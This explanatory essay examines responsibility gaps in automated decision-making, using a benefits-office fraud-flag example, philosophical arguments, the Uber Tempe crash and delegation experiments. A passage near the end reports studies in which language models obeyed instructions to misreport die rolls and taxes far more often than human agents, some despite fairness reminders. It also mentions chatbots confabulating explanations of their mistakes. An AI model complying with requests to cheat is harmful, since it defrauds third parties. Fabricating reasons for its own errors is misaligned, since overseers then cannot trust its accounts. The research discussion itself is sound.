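Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, distinguishes compensating for harm from being punished for it. The law can ensure compensation by making a company pay whether or not it was at fault, or by setting up an insurance fund, but neither identifies someone who deserves punishment. Danaher cites experiments in which people chose punishments according to how serious a wrong was and how blameworthy the wrongdoer was, even when they said they cared more about deterrence. He expects robots to cause more harm as they do more work, and people to look for someone who deserves punishment. But the robot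 will lack the necessary mental capacities, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. Large teams make this worse, because even if each of several hundred programmers deserves a little blame, no one deserves enough to be proportionate to a death.

Danaher admits that someone who believes in punishing only the guilty may see no gap here, since no guilty person goes free. He worries that people who still want to punish someone may choose a scapegoat. A possible remedy is a rule that senior managers answer for their company's robots, as commanders answer for their troops. Managers would know the rule in advance and have a reason to be careful, but some could be punished for harm that even a careful manager would not have prevented. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), a reply to Danaher, instead challenges the intuitions behind the wish to punish.

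In the benefits office case, the agency can return the man's money with interest. He may still want to know who decided that he was a fraud, and he can't learn that from a payment from an insurance fund.

### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people use one name for at least four problems:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
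|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain her own decision to those it affects | A doctor can't tell a patient why the software reached the diagnosis she gave him |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a public decision to citizens | A private contractor can't or won't say why a US state's welfare software made mistakes |
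| Active responsibility | People who recognise and carry out their duty to prevent harm | A technology manager sincerely believes that her product's harmful side effects are not her concern |

"Moral accountability" here means only the everyday expectation that people can give reasons for what they do, whereas Porter and colleagues used it to mean a kind of blame.

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. The other gaps can exist even when someone is clearly to blame. The manager in the last example might deserve blame because she neglected her duty, so a gap in active responsibility can help to identify who is at fault. Conversely, the benefits agency could explain exactly how its software produced the flag and show that everyone had taken proper care. The man would then have a full explanation but no one to blame.

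The gaps also have different causes. A doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis because nobody can interpret the network that made it, while the welfare contractor may know why its software failed and keep the reason secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also describe how caseworkers, who used to meet citizens and had considerable freedom to decide their cases, have lost much of that freedom to the programmers who turn laws into software and the analysts who manage the data. Citizens rarely meet these programmers and analysts. This shift can happen even without machine learning.

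### Many hands and majority votes

Gaps in responsibility can arise without any software. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands", which is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. For example, one office drafts a benefit rule, another supplies the figures, a third checks the wording, and a minister signs a two-page summary. The rule may ruin people even if each of them does their small part reasonably well.

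Software can increase the number of people involved in a decision. The man's income record may come from his employer, pass through the tax office and reach the benefits agency after somebody has merged it with another database. If the merged record is wrong, he may not know whom to ask for a correction. Early decisions can also become hard to trace. Longo describes how a screen that prioritises certain alerts can gradually set the standard for how an organisation works. The screen's designer may have left by then.

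When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to identify a person who did something wrong, or harm can result even though nobody did anything wrong. An investigator with access to every email could solve the first problem but not the second. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the current concept of a responsibility gap is defective and proposes two narrower concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

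Even a small committee can produce the second problem. Suppose the man appeals, and three officials decide whether the agency's fraud claim stands. The rules define fraud by two criteria: he didn't report some of his income, and he knew he had to report it. The panel votes on each criterion separately.

| Official | Had unreported income | Knew the rule | Would uphold the fraud claim |
|---|---|---|---|
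| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Both criteria pass by two votes to one, so the panel upholds the fraud claim, even though two of its three members think the man is innocent. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If there are three criteria and each official rejects a different one, all three pass by two votes to one, and the panel finds the man guilty although every member thinks he is innocent.

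Suppose he is innocent. Ben and Cora can each say that they voted honestly on both questions and thought the man should win. Ana did think he was guilty, but she could not have convicted him alone. It is also hard to blame whoever designed the procedure, because a direct vote on guilt would clear the man by two votes to one without giving the panel a reason that most of its members accept. Most of them think he meets each criterion.

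### Nobody responsible, or several people

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define these problems more precisely. They start from the principle that a person is responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise, and they interpret "could have done otherwise" strictly. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if it happened and she had an option that would have prevented it whatever the others did. If everyone acts at the same time, and $O(a)$ means that the actions $a$ led to the bad outcome, person $i$ is responsible when

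$$O(a)\;\wedge\;\exists a_i'\;\forall a_{-i}'\;\;\neg O(a_i',a_{-i}')$$

Here $a_i'$ is something else that she could have done, and $a_{-i}'$ stands for anything the others might do. There is a gap if the bad outcome happens and nobody meets this condition. There is diffusion of responsibility if two or more people meet it. (Psychologists usually mean something more by diffusion, namely that each person feels or receives less responsibility because others share it. The formal definition only counts the people.)

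Two factories on a river show the difference. It takes 15 kg of a certain pollutant to kill the fish, and both factories dump all the pollutant they have at the same time.

| Factory A has | Factory B has | Who could have guaranteed that the fish lived | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A | One factory is responsible |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A and B | Diffusion |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither | Gap |

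By this test, the appeal panel has a gap, because any official who votes to clear the man can lose to the other two. The result reverses if we change the test slightly and count officials as responsible when they could have changed the verdict with everyone else's votes held fixed. Ben could have changed it by voting "no" on the income, Cora by voting "no" on the rule, and Ana by changing either of her votes. All three are then responsible, so the same verdict is a case of diffusion.

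The strict test excuses too many people to serve as a general theory of blame. Jiang and Naumov discuss a prisoner who can escape execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support him. If both refuse and he turns out to be innocent, the strict test holds nobody responsible, because neither could have guaranteed his survival. Yet either refusal was enough to ensure his death, and Jiang and Naumov mention another notion of responsibility that would hold both responsible. Whether a case has a responsibility gap can therefore depend as much on the definition of responsibility as on the facts.

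#### Why avoiding both problems can require a dictator

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) summarises a result that Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved in 2018 about decisions like the panel's. Because a single voter can almost never guarantee an outcome in these settings, Braham and van Hees use the looser test of whether a person failed to take the most effective action against it. They consider gaps, which they call voids, and fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different parts of the outcome. Fragmentation differs from diffusion, in which several people are responsible for the same outcome.

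The version of the appeal with three criteria roughly illustrates fragmentation. Each finding has two officials who can answer for it, but nobody supported all three findings that the verdict needed. Braham and van Hees showed that in such settings, a procedure that never produces voids or fragmentation must be a dictatorship, where one person determines the group's decision. Intuitively, if different people can settle different criteria, some pattern of votes will produce a verdict whose parts come from different people. A dictatorship prevents this because the same person settles every criterion.

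An agency could adopt that solution by letting one senior official decide each appeal. The man would know whom to blame, but he would lose the protection of a panel, which exists so that his case doesn't depend on one person's prejudice or bad day. The looser test, taken alone, also has the odd result that Ben would be at fault for voting honestly, because his most effective way to prevent the guilty verdict was to vote "no" on both questions, including the one where he believed the answer was "yes".

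Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved a related result for decisions that people make in turn, knowing what the others have done. With two people, only a dictatorship avoids diffusion. With more than two, avoiding it requires the process to give one person, at some point, the power to choose any of the outcomes. Responsibility is diffused, for example, when a US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, because both could have made it law. A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no individual voter is responsible under the strict test.

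Changing the order in which people act is sometimes enough to make someone responsible for a shared decision, without the need for a dictator. Jiang and Naumov imagine Ann, Bob and Charles at a dance contest that requires a woman and a man in the same colour. They choose their costumes separately, all pick different colours, and are out of the contest. Nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses last and can see the men's costumes, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team fails. The office equivalent would be a final reviewer who sees all the evidence and can reject the decision.

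Someone may also be responsible for the gap itself. Suppose both factories have 20 kg and A acts first. Once A dumps its pollutant, the fish will die whatever B does. A could not have guaranteed their survival, because B might have dumped its own. But if A had held back, B would have been responsible for any deaths, so A is responsible for the gap. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews because the chair never assigned a reviewer. They prove that if each person acts once, in turn and knowing all earlier actions, someone is always responsible at some level.

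In the benefits office, this points to the manager who never assigned anyone to tell officers the error rate. But the proof concerns what people could have done, and assumes they knew what others had done before them. It can't show that the manager deserves blame, because he may have had good reason to think the vendor had already told the officers.

### When trust becomes an excuse

The officer has all the control the strict test requires, since no letter goes out without her signature. If nobody is to blame for the letter, it must be because of what she and the others didn't know, which is where perceived expertise matters.

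Sparrow noticed that the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. He describes a fighter pilot whose computer combines radar and other data into moving icons that mark each aircraft as a friend or an enemy. The pilot has seconds to decide whether to fire and no other way to identify the aircraft. If an icon is wrong and he shoots down a friendly aircraft, he has fired freely, but with good reason to believe it was an enemy.

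The officer could be in a similar position. Suppose her agency, unlike in the earlier figures, investigated 200 randomly chosen flags, found that 194 were correct, and told her so. She reads the man's file carefully, finds nothing unusual and believes the flag. She is wrong, but her belief was reasonable, and it would be unfair to blame her for it. Over 1,000 such flags, she would be wrong about roughly 30 people and have the same excuse each time. The manager could predict roughly how many people would be wrongly flagged, but not which ones. He might still deserve blame for stopping people's rent money before giving them a hearing. If he arranged quick hearings and nobody could have made the software more accurate, it is hard to find anyone who deserves blame for the remaining mistakes.

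This is a stronger case for a gap than Matthias's elevator, because it depends on the software being good rather than unpredictable. Matthias said that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do, and they also have most reason to defer to it in those cases. The better the officer's reasons for trusting a flag, the less she deserves blame for believing it when it is wrong.

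But the reasons have to be good. In the original example, only about 27% of the flags were right, and the officer had only a red marker and a score to go on. The marker and score explain why she believed the flag, but they don't show that she was justified. If the vendor had told her that the software was "95% accurate", which was true across all claims, she would have a better excuse, and the vendor would be more to blame. And if she had noticed that the man's employer appeared twice in his payroll record, she would not be excused for ignoring it, even if the software had an excellent track record.

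Excuses of this kind can also depend on one another. The officer trusts the software because she assumes her manager had it tested. The manager assumes the vendor tested it. The vendor did test it, but against the agency's fraud records, which it assumed were correct, although some of the people in them had simply given up and repaid. Each of them relies on someone who seems better placed to know, and nobody has checked whether the people in those records committed fraud. If all three had good reason for their assumptions, there may be a real gap in responsibility. But the officer could have asked for the test results in a short email, and her excuse would be much better if she had asked and received a false answer.

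## The view that people remain responsible and institutions obscure it

The officer never sent that email. Critics of the responsibility gap think that choices like this one matter more than anything about the software. People decided to buy the program, to stop payments based on its flags, and not to measure how often the flags were wrong. These critics say that if nobody seems responsible for the letter, that is because of how the agency organises its work.

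### The decision to use the system

Matthias argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to answer for what it does. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) describe the reply that even if nobody could have predicted a particular harm, somebody chose to use an unpredictable machine for the job and could have chosen not to. They credit this reply partly to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich.

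In Himmelreich's example, unlike Sparrow's, the surrendering soldiers die by mistake. A commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region, and it mistakes the soldiers for legitimate targets. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if it would happen if she gave a certain order but not otherwise, and if this would also be true in similar situations. The commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, because in a slightly different situation it might have chosen another target or none. But she does control whether the drone puts anyone at risk, since it stays on the ground without her order. Himmelreich compares her to a killer with two captives and a machine that picks one of them at random to kill. The killer can't control which captive dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason.

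The same is true of the benefits manager, even if 97% of his software's flags are right. He can't know which honest people will get a letter, but he decides whether the office takes the risk.

Unlike the killer, who wanted someone to die, the manager wants no one to be wrongly accused. Himmelreich therefore adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise to the ranger's family, even if sending the team was the right decision. Whether she also deserves blame depends on what evidence she had and what her job required of her.

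Himmelreich's argument shows that someone must answer for the decision, but not that someone deserves blame. A careful manager might owe the wrongly accused man an explanation without having done anything wrong, so there may still be a gap in culpability. But the argument makes it much harder for an agency to argue that nobody can explain the decision to use the software.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that technology creates a gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two possibilities. If we can trace the machine's action back to a responsible person, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine can't deserve blame, then nobody deserves it and the demand for a culprit is unfounded.

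The second half can look like a trick, because it removes the gap on the grounds that the victim was wrong to want someone to blame. It is a fair reply to anyone who infers a gap only from the victim's anger, since people also get angry about pure accidents. But someone still has to investigate which of the two possibilities is true of a given letter, and the agency would benefit from concluding early that nobody was at fault.

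Tigard's other point, which is more useful in practice, is that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, of which blame is only one. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021), he follows the philosopher David Shoemaker in separating judgements about a person's character, about her regard for others, and about her reasons. A person is answerable in Shoemaker's sense if she could say why she did one thing instead of another. The claimant can ask the officer why she signed the letter instead of sending his file to an investigator. If she replies that she had forty files and three minutes for each, her answer may excuse her, and he also learns that he should ask whoever set the target.

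But answers are not always true. Vallor and Vierkant point out that people often don't know why they acted and make up a reason when asked, and that chatbots do something similar when asked to explain a mistake. The claimant would do well to check the officer's answer against the office's records.

Vallor and Vierkant agree with much of what Tigard says but think he is too optimistic about how well these practices will work for AI. A friend who lets someone down sees the disappointment and has a reason to behave better, because the friendship matters to both of them. Software can't feel reproach, and the people who build and run it seldom meet the people it harms. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap. People are still responsible for the fraud letters, but they may never feel any pressure to change.

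### Not knowing what one should have known

Ignorance excuses people only if they were not at fault for being ignorant. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter which denies that autonomous AI necessarily creates a responsibility gap, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light, causes an accident and says she didn't know the rule. She is still responsible because drivers have a duty to know it. Another driver has epilepsy and injures a cyclist during a seizure. He had no control of the car at that moment, but he is responsible because he knew about the risk when he got in. The chapter applies the same standard to people who use autonomous systems, though it accepts that there may be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

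In 1983, the philosopher Holly Smith analysed culpable ignorance as a sequence of two acts. A person fails to learn something she should have learned, and later causes harm because she doesn't know it. In Smith's best-known example, a doctor gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages the baby's eyes. He would have known the danger if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal.

Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor is to blame for the injury or only for not reading the journal. Another doctor might have read just as little and never treated such a baby, and it seems odd that luck should make one of them a worse person than the other. Yet most people would expect the first doctor to feel worse, and the baby's parents would have a complaint only against him. Either way, the fault existed before anyone was hurt, so an agency could look for such faults before the first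 letter went out.

The benefits officer was at fault for not knowing the error rate if she had reason to think it mattered, could have found it with reasonable effort, and had a duty to try. She knew that she didn't know it, and that a wrong letter could lead to someone losing his home. If she was at fault for not asking, she is also to blame for the letter only if the answer would have changed what she did. She would probably not have signed if someone had told her that 27% of flags were right, but she would have signed more confidently if the vendor had told her that the software was "95% accurate".

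The best reply on behalf of junior staff is that they often lack the power or the skill to ask. To get a useful answer, the officer would have to ask what share of the flags was right, and few people without training in statistics would know how much that differs from the software's overall accuracy. The answer might take weeks while her files pile up, and if she keeps asking, her manager may decide that she is difficult. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, count constant rush and a culture of "no bad news" among the preconditions of disaster, and think both are widespread in the technology sector.

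More senior people can also be refused information they need. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show whether they were shut. Captains at the company had already asked for such a light, and managers had dismissed the idea. A benefits officer, who has less standing than a ferry captain, may likewise be unable to get the error rate of an automated system.

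The reply defends the officer well, but it does not defend the people who had the power she lacked. The ferry managers could have installed the light. The benefits manager could have sent investigators to check 200 randomly chosen flags, which requires no knowledge of programming. There would be a gap in responsibility only if everyone who could have ordered such a check had a good reason not to, and not having been asked would not usually be a good reason.

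### How the responsible person becomes hard to find

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares some searches for a culprit to stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped the gum is responsible but is now far away, so the person who stepped in it may feel almost as if nobody is to blame. An institution can create the same impression even when the people responsible are still there.

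The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in 1996, long before most agencies used machine learning. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, return to them in an article about newer systems:

- many hands, the problem that Thompson had named in 1980
- bugs, when developers treat errors as an unavoidable part of software
- the computer as scapegoat, when people blame the machine as though it were a moral agent
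- ownership without liability, when companies own and profit from software but deny responsibility for the harm it does

A claimant may meet all four in one afternoon. He rings the agency, and the officer says the computer flagged him. Her manager explains that the income data came from the tax office, which got it from an employer. The vendor says every statistical model makes some mistakes, and its contract excludes liability for them. Each statement may be true, which makes them hard to argue with, but none explains why the agency stopped his payments before checking whether the flag was right.

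One of Nissenbaum's main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer had replaced the physical safeguards used in earlier models with software and told hospitals that overdoses were impossible. According to Kroll and colleagues, overconfidence in the design led people to ignore or discount the incidents. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the physicist Fritz Hager and the machine's operator kept trying until they could reproduce the fault, which appeared when the operator corrected an entry quickly. The fault was an ordinary bug that people could discover, but calling it a bug did not explain why the machine had no working safeguard against it.

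The fourth barrier is about liability, but the others would remain even if the vendor had to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and Nissenbaum is one of several writers who emphasise answerability instead.

These barriers make it harder for outsiders to find who is responsible. The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people avoid feeling responsible themselves. He described displacement of responsibility, in which people see their actions as an authority's orders, and diffusion, in which they see them as a small part of what a group does. In a 1975 experiment, he and two colleagues asked participants to punish other people's mistakes with electric shocks, which were fake. Participants chose stronger shocks when they believed the victim would receive the average of three people's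 choices than when they believed their own choice alone would count. An officer who thinks "the software decided" is displacing her responsibility, and one who thinks "three of us handled this file" is diffusing it. But Bandura was writing about human authorities, and only experiments can show whether people displace responsibility onto software in the same way.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody". She thought it could be more tyrannical than rule by one person because no one is left to ask for an explanation. But she did not think this made the people inside a bureaucracy innocent. When she wrote about the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, she rejected the defence that he had been only a cog in a machine. A court tries a person, so it can ask why he became a cog and why he remained one. Wrongful benefit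 letters are not remotely comparable to Eichmann's crimes, but one can also ask anyone who works in an office why they carried on.

The economist Dan Davies describes a more everyday mechanism, the accountability sink, in his book *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). This is a rule or system that breaks the link between a decision and anyone able to change it. When an airline cancels a flight, the passengers complain to the gate agent, who did not make the decision and can't reverse it. She also can't pass their anger on to the people who wrote the policy. The passengers may feel guilty for shouting at her, and the policy stays the same.

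Under the benefits office's rule, a flag plus a signature stops payment. Suppose 49 honest people appeal and win, as in the earlier example. If the appeals panel refunds them one at a time and nobody tells the manager, each gets their money back but the rule remains in force. The agency has 49 pieces of evidence that something is wrong with the flags, but they never reach the manager, who could act on them.

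Removing all such rules would make things worse. A fixed rule stops an officer from cutting off people she dislikes, and it protects her from claimants who threaten her. But nobody who can change the rule hears about the mistakes it causes. An agency can fix this without giving the officer more discretion, for example by requiring the manager to read every successful appeal and explain in writing why he kept the rule.

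### The Uber crash in Arizona

Sometimes blame falls mostly on one person. In 2016 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company behind it.

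On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later reconstructed what the car had done. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched between these categories several times. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict she would cross the car's path. Its designers had made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The system calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms. It began to slow the car and sounded an alert 0.2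 seconds before impact.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over when the system failed. She spent most of the last six seconds looking down and took the wheel just before the car hit Herzberg. Police said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another device.

Uber had set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. It had also reduced the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one. Its managers could have watched recordings from inside the cars to check whether drivers were paying attention, but they rarely did. The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors.

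Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She could brake and steer, her job was to watch the road, and an attentive driver might well have stopped in time. But she didn't choose to work alone, and she had no say over the one-second delay or the disabled automatic braking. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and Uber could have planned for that. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only person prosecuted.

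This is the opposite of diffusion, but a company may benefit from either. If blame spreads over a hundred people, none of them has much reason to change anything, and if it all falls on the driver, the company can replace her and keep its procedures. Uber did make changes after the crash, including putting two people in each car again. Kroll and colleagues see the same risk in current AI safety work, some of which relies on users and operators to notice problems after a system is in use. They say this can end up "laundering responsibility" to consumers or front-line developers. The benefits officer, whose name is on the letter, is in a similar position.

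### Deliberate avoidance and unplanned drift

None of this shows that anyone set out to escape blame. The manager may have avoided learning the error rate because he suspected it was high, or he may never have thought about it. Kroll and colleagues discuss the "drift towards failure", in which an organisation gradually stops doing checks that seem unnecessary because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Some of their examples look more like drift or honest error than avoidance. One US system for allocating extra healthcare used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients spent less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias but missed this. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals on the shuttle's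 booster rockets could fail in the cold, but the organisation had grown used to warning signs and never made proper use of that knowledge. The Boeing 737 MAX case is closer to avoidance. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military aircraft was evidence enough, although the version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways that nobody had explained to pilots.

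Danaher argues that it is sometimes good to avoid responsibility on purpose. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will fail one of them whatever she does, and the choice may haunt her. Letting a machine choose could spare her, but only if other people don't hold her responsible for its choice. Danaher claims this only for some tragic choices, where every option leaves a serious moral obligation unmet. The fraud letter did not involve such a choice, because the agency could have investigated the man before it stopped his payments.

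Documents are the most direct evidence of avoidance. If the manager received a report on wrong flags in March and signed an order for more letters in April, he can't say he didn't know. Public inquiries can force institutions to release such records, as they did over the British Post Office's Horizon software and Australia's Robodebt scheme. In Uber's case, the press later reported that a manager had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the test cars were routinely in accidents, but five days is a short time from which to judge whether the executives were ignoring the warning.

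Records of warnings can also mislead. After a disaster, investigators look for the memo that predicted it and have less reason to count the memos that predicted disasters that never happened. A manager who gets fifty warnings a month may unintentionally miss the important one. People who deliberately avoid knowing something may also be careful about what they write down.

What an institution measures can therefore help distinguish carelessness from avoidance. An agency that has merely become careless should lose track of welcome and unwelcome figures alike. If an agency knows each week how much money its fraud letters recovered but has never counted how many went to honest people, avoidance becomes more likely, though not proven, since a minister may have asked only about the money.

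A better test is to offer the manager the missing information for free, for example by having an outside auditor check 200 random flags. A manager who had never thought about the error rate would have little reason to refuse. If he did refuse, or agreed only if the officers never saw the results, it would be hard to believe that he just hadn't thought of asking.

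## Whether delegating to AI reduces guilt and blame

A manager who refuses an audit may want to avoid other people's blame, or he may want to keep thinking well of himself. Software could help with both, and experiments have to measure them separately. Felt responsibility is what the person who delegated reports about herself, and blame is what other people assign to her when they hear what happened. An officer who sends a wrong letter might feel no guilt but lose her job, or she might still feel guilty after everyone else has forgiven her.

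Behaviour offers a less direct test. If handing a task to a machine reduces guilt, as Bandura thought obeying an authority did, we would expect people to let machines do things for them that they would not do themselves.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that looked for this effect. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls. An honest report earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

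The first experiment had 597 participants. One group typed in the numbers themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| Typed in each number themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
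| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to use the program. The results were nearly the same among those who did.

Köbis and colleagues explain the decline by plausible deniability. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state the lie, as they would when writing a rule that turns every two into a six. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview about the research, compares using the dial to telling someone to minimise one's taxes and then looking the other way. Similarly, a benefits manager who tells a vendor to recover as much money as possible never has to say that some honest people will lose their rent money.

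The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have been honest about 14% of the time. Most participants presumably did not choose at random, and the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories. But random settings would also have raised the reports, and anyone who moved the dial one notch from accuracy counted as a partial cheat, even if they meant little by it. The drop from 95% to 75% is harder to dismiss because both groups had to enter specific numbers. Köbis and colleagues had not expected it, since a written rule leaves no room for deniability. Perhaps people find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to lie repeatedly.

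People also did not seem to seek out delegation to avoid guilt or blame. About half of participants chose the program however they had to instruct it, although Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would choose it when it took vague instructions. In later experiments, after people had tried both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% said they would rather do it themselves next time. Even most of those who had cheated said this.

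In those later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. They classified about a quarter of their die-roll instructions as asking for some cheating, with no detectable difference between the two kinds of agent. In a tax task, participants earned money and then had to declare it, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of this income and machines to declare 82.9%. So the temptation seems to come mostly from how much people can leave unsaid in an instruction, and much less from giving it to a machine.

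The instructions people wrote for human agents and for language models differed far less than the agents' responses did. When asked to cheat as much as possible, language models obeyed about 95% of the time with die rolls and about 60% with taxes. Human agents obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. When the researchers swapped the two sets of instructions, many humans still refused and the language models still obeyed.

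Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all of which have newer successors, so the percentages may be different today. Adding warnings reduced the cheating, and an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instruction worked best. With die rolls, three of the four models still cheated most of the time after a general reminder about fairness and integrity.

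Refusing an order matters for responsibility because it makes the person who gave the order notice what they asked for. A manager who tells an officer to reject valid appeals risks an argument, and perhaps a call to a newspaper. If the manager can get the same result by changing a setting, they may never have to defend the decision to anyone.

The findings above don't measure guilt. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions at the end of the experiments but found no clear pattern. Feeling less guilty is a plausible reason that people cheated more when they delegated to a machine, but the emotions they reported don't confirm it.

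### Wanting the machine to be good at the job

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people directly how responsible they felt. In two studies at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, more than 5,600 people faced a choice between a $5 donation for one child's mosquito net, which was the default, and a $7 donation for seven children's vitamin A. The choice did not affect participants' pay. In the versions with real donations, the researchers carried out about one decision in ten. Before choosing, people could hand the decision to an AI or, in other versions, to another participant, but they would then not find out which charity got the money.

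In the first study, whose 800 participants were mostly students, 17% delegated when they could delegate to an AI and 6.75% when they could delegate to a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%. The higher rates for AI are surprising because people usually say in surveys that they want humans to make moral decisions.

People who delegated reported less responsibility than people who didn't, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. The difference was 0.24 points larger with an AI than with a human delegate. But people who already felt little responsibility may have been more likely to delegate, and Hüholt and Szech say they can't tell whether the delegating or the low sense of responsibility came first. Among people who made the decision themselves, felt responsibility was slightly higher when they could have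 delegated to an AI rather than a human, as one would expect if the AI had attracted the people who felt least responsible.

The students also explained their choices. Of those who delegated to an AI, 44% said it would make a better decision and 19% wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to a human, 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. These percentages are a little misleading because many more students chose the AI. In absolute numbers, 13 students delegated to the AI to hand over responsibility and 12 delegated to a human for the same reason, while 30 expected a better decision from the AI and only one expected it from a human. Most of the AI's extra popularity therefore came from students who said it would make a better decision.

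Participants who hoped the AI would judge more wisely than they would had little reason to expect this. The instructions included no information about how the AI worked or how good it was. The researchers had trained a neural network to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves, so its judgement was modelled on other people's.

Hüholt and Szech tested whether wanting to delegate a decision affects what people believe about AI by making the donation real for some participants and hypothetical for others. An honest estimate of AI's ability should be the same in both cases. Participants who could delegate to an AI rated AI's capability at 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Those who could delegate to a person rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned participants to these versions at random and included the ratings of those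 who did not delegate, so the difference can't arise simply because people who already thought highly of AI chose to delegate to it. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people raise their opinion of AI to justify handing it a hard decision.

If they are right, perceived expertise is partly a result of wanting to delegate. The benefits officer might start to think the software is an expert because she doesn't want to decide whether a man loses his rent money, rather than stop checking because she already thought it was one. A survey showing that officers who admire the software check it least would fit both explanations, but the remedies differ. Telling officers the error rate should work well if they are misinformed, but an officer who needs the software to be good has a motive to doubt the figure or avoid asking for it. A manageable workload and a colleague to share hard cases with might help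 her more.

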